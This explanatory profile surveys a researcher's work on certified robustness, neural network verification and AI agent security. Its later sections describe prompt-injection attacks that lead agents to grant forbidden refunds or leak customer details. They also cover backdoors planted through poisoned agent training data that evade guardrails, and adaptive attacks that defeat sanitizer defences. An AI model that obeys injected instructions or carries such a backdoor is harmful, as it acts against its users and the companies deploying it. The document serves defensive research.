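Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so earlier researchers had trained special classifiers or added a network to remove the noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr, Dvijotham, Kolter and two colleagues (2022) used existing models instead. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many steps, so it can already clean up a noisy picture. The team chose the step that matched the amount of noise in the image, ran the diffusion model once at that step and passed the result to a standard classifier. Running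 all the steps was slower and less accurate, probably because the model began to add details that weren't in the original image.

On ImageNet, the method certified 71.1% of images as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier method. At a radius of 3, however, it certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. It also used models trained on extra data, which most of the methods it was compared with did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the denoiser.

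A radius of 0.5 is small for a picture of this size. Within it, an attacker can change every colour value by about a third of a brightness level, or a few values by much more. The method also has to estimate the probability p from 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, so the certificate holds with high statistical confidence but not with certainty. Later work has continued with the method, including *Beyond Classification* (2025), which examines it on other tasks such as estimating depth from images.

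### Proving that an answer is correct

A network can be robust and still give wrong answers, so robustness is only part of correctness. For most image tasks, nobody can write a rule that defines the right answer for every possible picture. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) chose a mathematical task for which such a rule exists.

Compressed sensing is the task of recovering a long list of numbers from a smaller set of measurements, which is possible when most of the numbers are zero. The network took the measurements as input and predicted which positions held non-zero values. Solving a set of linear equations then gives the values at those positions.

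The proof had to show that every position's score was positive when its value was non-zero and negative otherwise. There are more than two million ways to place 5 non-zero values in a list of 50, so checking each pattern separately would take too long. M. Pawan Kumar, Alessandro De Palma, Stanforth and the two lead authors found a quick way to bound the network over all the patterns at once. Their method calculates the least that each position could contribute to a weighted sum, then picks the required number of the smallest contributions. The full verifier combines this calculation with bounds on the network's layers.

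The team trained and verified networks for lists of up to 50 numbers. To their knowledge, these were the first networks for a precise computational task to have a complete, automatically generated proof of correctness. The proof assumes that the number of non-zero values is known and that none of them is too close to zero. Bunel and colleagues also verified networks for cases where some measurements reveal only whether a quantity is above a threshold, and where traditional algorithms have no known guarantee.

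### Where verification stands in 2026

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part that year. Eleven entered in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the leading tools combine branch and bound with fast bounds computed on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0 points in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built by "vibe coding", or having AI write the program, came second with 2,278.6.

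The competition also gives a rough measure of progress since 2018. One of its new benchmarks uses networks trained with MTL-IBP, a method that Dvijotham published in 2024 with De Palma, Bunel, Kumar, Stanforth and Alessio Lomuscio. MTL-IBP trains networks on a mixture of the loss under attack and the loss from interval bounds. The table compares the best of these CIFAR-10 networks with the results of interval training in 2018.

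| Largest change per pixel | Proven correct, 2018 | Proven correct, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 50.02% | 66.04% |
| 8/255 | 32.04% | 35.49% |

The comparison is approximate because the networks and solvers differ, but eight years of work brought a large improvement for very small changes and only a few percentage points for larger ones. Across the benchmark's six networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

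Verifiers also contain errors. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect or unsupported answers from one unfinished tool, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. In the long term, they want every tool to produce a proof for each property it reports as verified, so that others can check the result.

They still describe neural network verification as an open problem. One benchmark on chatbot safety shows how far it is from covering a whole language model. The network to be verified is a classifier with 128 hidden neurons, which receives a sentence as a list of 30 numbers. A much larger language model produces those numbers, and the proof does not cover that model.

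### Other work at Google

Dvijotham also worked on generative models at Google. In *Helping or Herding?*, Jacob Eisenstein, Dvijotham and colleagues studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Combining several reward models made it harder for the language model to earn high scores with bad answers, but could not eliminate the problem because the reward models made similar mistakes. Dvijotham also shared two best paper awards in 2024. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* won at ICML, a machine learning conference, and *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* won at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

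## What has Dvijotham done and argued on the security of AI agents since 2024?

An attacker who fools an image classifier gets a wrong label, but one who fools an AI agent can get it to send a file or issue a refund. Agents also read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers. The language model behind an agent receives this text alongside the user's request, so it may follow an instruction that came from someone else. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, to make it act against its user.

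The proofs Dvijotham worked on at DeepMind need a precise set of permitted inputs, such as every image within two brightness levels of a given one. An email has no such limit, because its author can write anything.

Attackers are already trying this on the public web. According to AI News' *Google warns malicious web pages poisoning AI agents* (2026), Google researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages, and found a growing number with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The finding doesn't show how often agents follow these instructions.

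### ServiceNow's research plan

The research plan ServiceNow published in 2024 has no named author, so it is evidence of the team's views and not of Dvijotham's own. The team set aside many dangers that AI safety researchers study, such as bioterrorism, because the people using a company's AI are mostly its own employees and usually mean well. It was more concerned about outsiders who slip malicious documents or web pages into the company's work to gain access to its systems.

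The team wanted to design attacks that expose the risks of a particular deployment. It also wanted to trace an agent's decision back to its sources, so that investigators could find out why the agent had, for example, deleted a database. It asked where a company could realistically offer proofs of security, and what fundamental limits might prevent them. Finally, it wanted to use AI to help security analysts.

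ServiceNow called a mathematical guarantee of security the "holy grail", but warned that after nearly a decade of research the problem of adversarial examples was "nowhere close to being solved". It saw progress in three areas on which Dvijotham had published: randomized smoothing, formal verification and differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a result.

### DoomArena

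The team's main work on testing was DoomArena, software that adds attacks to existing tests of AI agents. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes three design principles. Dvijotham's former adviser Maryam Fazel is a co-author.

DoomArena is a *plug-in*, so researchers can attach it to a test that developers already use. An earlier framework, AgentDojo, worked only with its own tasks. DoomArena is also *configurable*. The tester chooses which part of the system the attacker controls, which attack to use and what counts as success. For an airline's assistant, the attacker might be a customer, and success might be a refund that the rules forbid. DoomArena is also *modular*. The code for an attack is separate from the code for the test, so the same attack can run in several tests.

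The team connected DoomArena to three sets of tests. Agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop in τ-Bench, complete tasks on websites in BrowserGym, and operate a computer in OSWorld. Boisvert and colleagues tested two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without a "judge", a second copy of GPT-4o that looked for signs of manipulation. The table gives attack success rates, the share of tasks in which the attacker achieved the goal.

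| What the attacker controlled | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user (airline) | 29.3% | 22.7% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| The product catalogue (shop) | 34.8% | 2.0% | 39.1% | 11.3% |
| The user and the catalogue (shop) | 70.8% | 21.9% | 39.5% | 20.6% |
| Banner advertisements (web forum) | 80.7% | 0.0% | 60.5% | 0.0% |

Claude resisted malicious users much better than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o did slightly better against a malicious catalogue designed to extract the customer's name and postcode. A company that tested models against only one of these threats could pick the wrong one for its needs.

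Controlling both the user and the catalogue doubled the attacker's success against GPT-4o but made almost no difference against Claude. Bansal, Boisvert and colleagues, including Dvijotham, reported in the ServiceNow article *AI agents, meet your doom* that in the shop, attempts to steal personal details and to get an unauthorised refund often helped each other, but interfered with each other when the user asked to return a product.

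Pop-ups worked against Claude in 88.5% of tasks on the web forum, but in 42.7% on a shopping site. Agents could read the pop-ups' text, but people couldn't see it.

LlamaGuard, a model made to screen text for harmful content, flagged none of the attacks, perhaps because its developers had not designed it for prompt injection. The judge did much better, but an agent had to abandon its task whenever the judge raised an alarm. In the shop, when there was no attack, adding the judge cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 51.3% to 15.9% but barely changed Claude's share. On the web forum, the judge stopped every banner attack, but neither agent completed a single task while under attack, so an attacker could still stop the agents from working.

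According to MATS, Dvijotham's research led to the framework that ServiceNow uses for AI security testing, which is probably DoomArena.

### Attacks during training

An attacker can also plant a weakness before anyone deploys the agent. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Malice in Agentland*, a paper from a project that Dvijotham led with Alexandre Drouin. Developers often have a strong model carry out tasks on real websites, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. If the strong model follows a prompt injection, its mistake becomes part of the training data. The cheaper model can then learn a backdoor, which is harmful behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

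The team tested this route and two others, in which the attacker supplied poisoned training data or a model that already had a backdoor. A few poisoned examples were enough to make agents leak confidential information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. The agents still did their ordinary tasks well, so a normal performance test would not reveal the problem. Further training that rewarded successful tasks improved the agents' work but left the backdoor in place.

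Four guardrail models and a method that inspects a model's weights failed to detect or prevent the behaviour. DoomArena's finding about guardrails was based on LlamaGuard, so these results are broader evidence against guardrails. The experiments used small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the success rates may differ for larger ones.

### Dvijotham's programme at MATS

As a mentor at MATS, Dvijotham offers research projects on better security tests, provable defences, and ways of specifying what an agent should do.

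According to his project description, existing security tests have software bugs and unrealistic tasks and attacks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) gave examples in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a paper Dvijotham supervised with Alexandre Lacoste. They found that some attacks in AgentDojo replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill it had to pay, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attacker. After they fixed this and some overly strict scoring rules, GPT-4o completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

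Another test, Agent Security Bench, had the opposite problem. It always included the attacker's tools in the small set available to the agent, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the team let the agent choose from all the tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also showed that a defence can stop every attack in a benchmark and still fail against stronger ones. Their "sanitizer" is a language model that rewrites tool outputs to remove suspicious instructions. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. The team then tried stronger attacks on AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks. Some disguised the injection as harmless information. A language model wrote others, using information about the defence and revising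 its attempts over ten rounds. Together, these attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the sanitizer and 75.5% of the time against PromptArmor, an earlier defence with a published attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo.

The abstract claims perfect security on four public benchmarks, but the paper reports a 16.3% attack success rate on Agent Security Bench. The team's explanation is that some of the attacker's tools there do nothing harmful, so the sanitizer does not remove them.

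The second area is provable defences for larger models. Besides randomized smoothing, Dvijotham's description mentions networks with Lipschitz layers, which limit how quickly the output can change. Suppose a classifier's score for "safe" exceeds its score for "unsafe" by 3, and the network's design guarantees that this lead changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in the input. No change smaller than 1.5 units can reverse the decision, and nobody has to trace the calculation through every layer for each new input to establish this.

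Dvijotham has worked on such networks with Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester, and dblp lists a 2024 conference paper by the three. It also lists a 2025 paper he wrote with Fazel and two others on certifying that a system can withstand an attacker who keeps adapting poisoned data while the system learns.

Dvijotham calls the third area the science of specification. He writes that researchers have done much work on evaluating and improving alignment, meaning how well AI systems do what people want, but far less on specifying the behaviour people want. The difficulty resembles one in his thesis, where an engineer had to write a cost function for a task that is easier to recognise than to define.

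Robotics and computer systems already have formal languages for describing unsafe behaviour, and Dvijotham wants to adapt these methods to AI agents. A rule might forbid a robot arm from entering a marked area while a person is there. A comparable rule for a shopping agent might allow refunds only to the card used to pay for the order, and software could check it every time the agent tried to issue a refund. "Treat customers fairly" is much harder to express formally. Dvijotham also wants to find out what the existing methods cannot express and to scale up autoformalization, in which software translates ordinary language into formal rules.

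Both October 2025 papers list ServiceNow as Dvijotham's affiliation, although he had returned to Google DeepMind by the time they appeared. They are therefore better evidence of his work at ServiceNow than of his current team's work.

### Evidence from 2026

A large public competition supports Dvijotham's emphasis on stronger tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

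These rates can't be compared with DoomArena's much higher ones, because DoomArena counted tasks and the competition counted every attempt, including people's early failures. Even a low rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but successes in the competition grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

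Unlike most attackers, the participants could also see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several messages. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are within one turn, not as an estimate of how often real-world attacks succeed.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) raise a more basic difficulty in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Suppose an agent receives an email asking for a travel refund and stating that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the approval is real, but otherwise the email is an attack. The wording is the same in both cases, so a filter can't distinguish them by looking for suspicious language. An agent that trusts such claims will accept some false ones, but rejecting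 them will block some legitimate requests.

One experiment tested whether two existing detectors could distinguish emails that claimed the user's authority from otherwise identical emails that did not. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detectors were given only the email, not what the user had authorised, so the experiment shows a limit of that kind of detector and is weaker evidence about detectors given both.

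Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection. When the user asked only for a summary, SecAlign sent an unauthorised reply to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority. The model it was based on did so for 54.0%. Neither model sent anything in response to more conventional injections from an earlier contest. Against a different email assistant, an automated attacker that manipulated the context succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a fixed set of attacks.

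The argument is informal, and it depends on the agent being unable to check the claim. If the agent can look up the approval in a record the attacker cannot change, it can accept the true claim and reject the false one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves call for better ways to verify context. Their conclusion is therefore strongest for agents that must decide from the text alone.

Dvijotham has no known published reply to either 2026 paper, but his MATS description already lists the limits of formal specification as a research question, so his programme leaves open whether every desirable behaviour can be written as a rule.

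### What a proof could cover

A proof of security needs a starting assumption. In cryptography, it might be that factoring very large numbers is hard. In other computer systems, it might be that an attacker cannot alter a piece of trusted software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that researchers have not yet worked out what the assumption should be for AI agents.

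*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes treating the model as untrusted and making the surrounding system enforce the rules. It examines eleven real attacks on agents and argues that this approach could have prevented them.

For example, a company could let its agent pay only accounts on an approved list and have an ordinary program check each payment. Engineers could then prove, without analysing the neural network, that no email can make the agent pay any other account, provided the attacker cannot change the program or the list. The proof would not show that an invoice from an approved supplier is genuine or that the amount is right. The rule would also block a legitimate payment to a new supplier until someone added the account.

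Restrictions like these can make an agent less useful. CaMeL, a defence that controls what an agent may do with untrusted data, has a published attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo, but an agent using it completed 53.6% of tasks when not under attack. An undefended agent completed 83.0% in tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

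Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz layers could support a narrower guarantee, perhaps a proof that a detector will still recognise a known malicious image after small changes to its pixels. That proof would not cover a completely new image or a false but plausible claim in an email.
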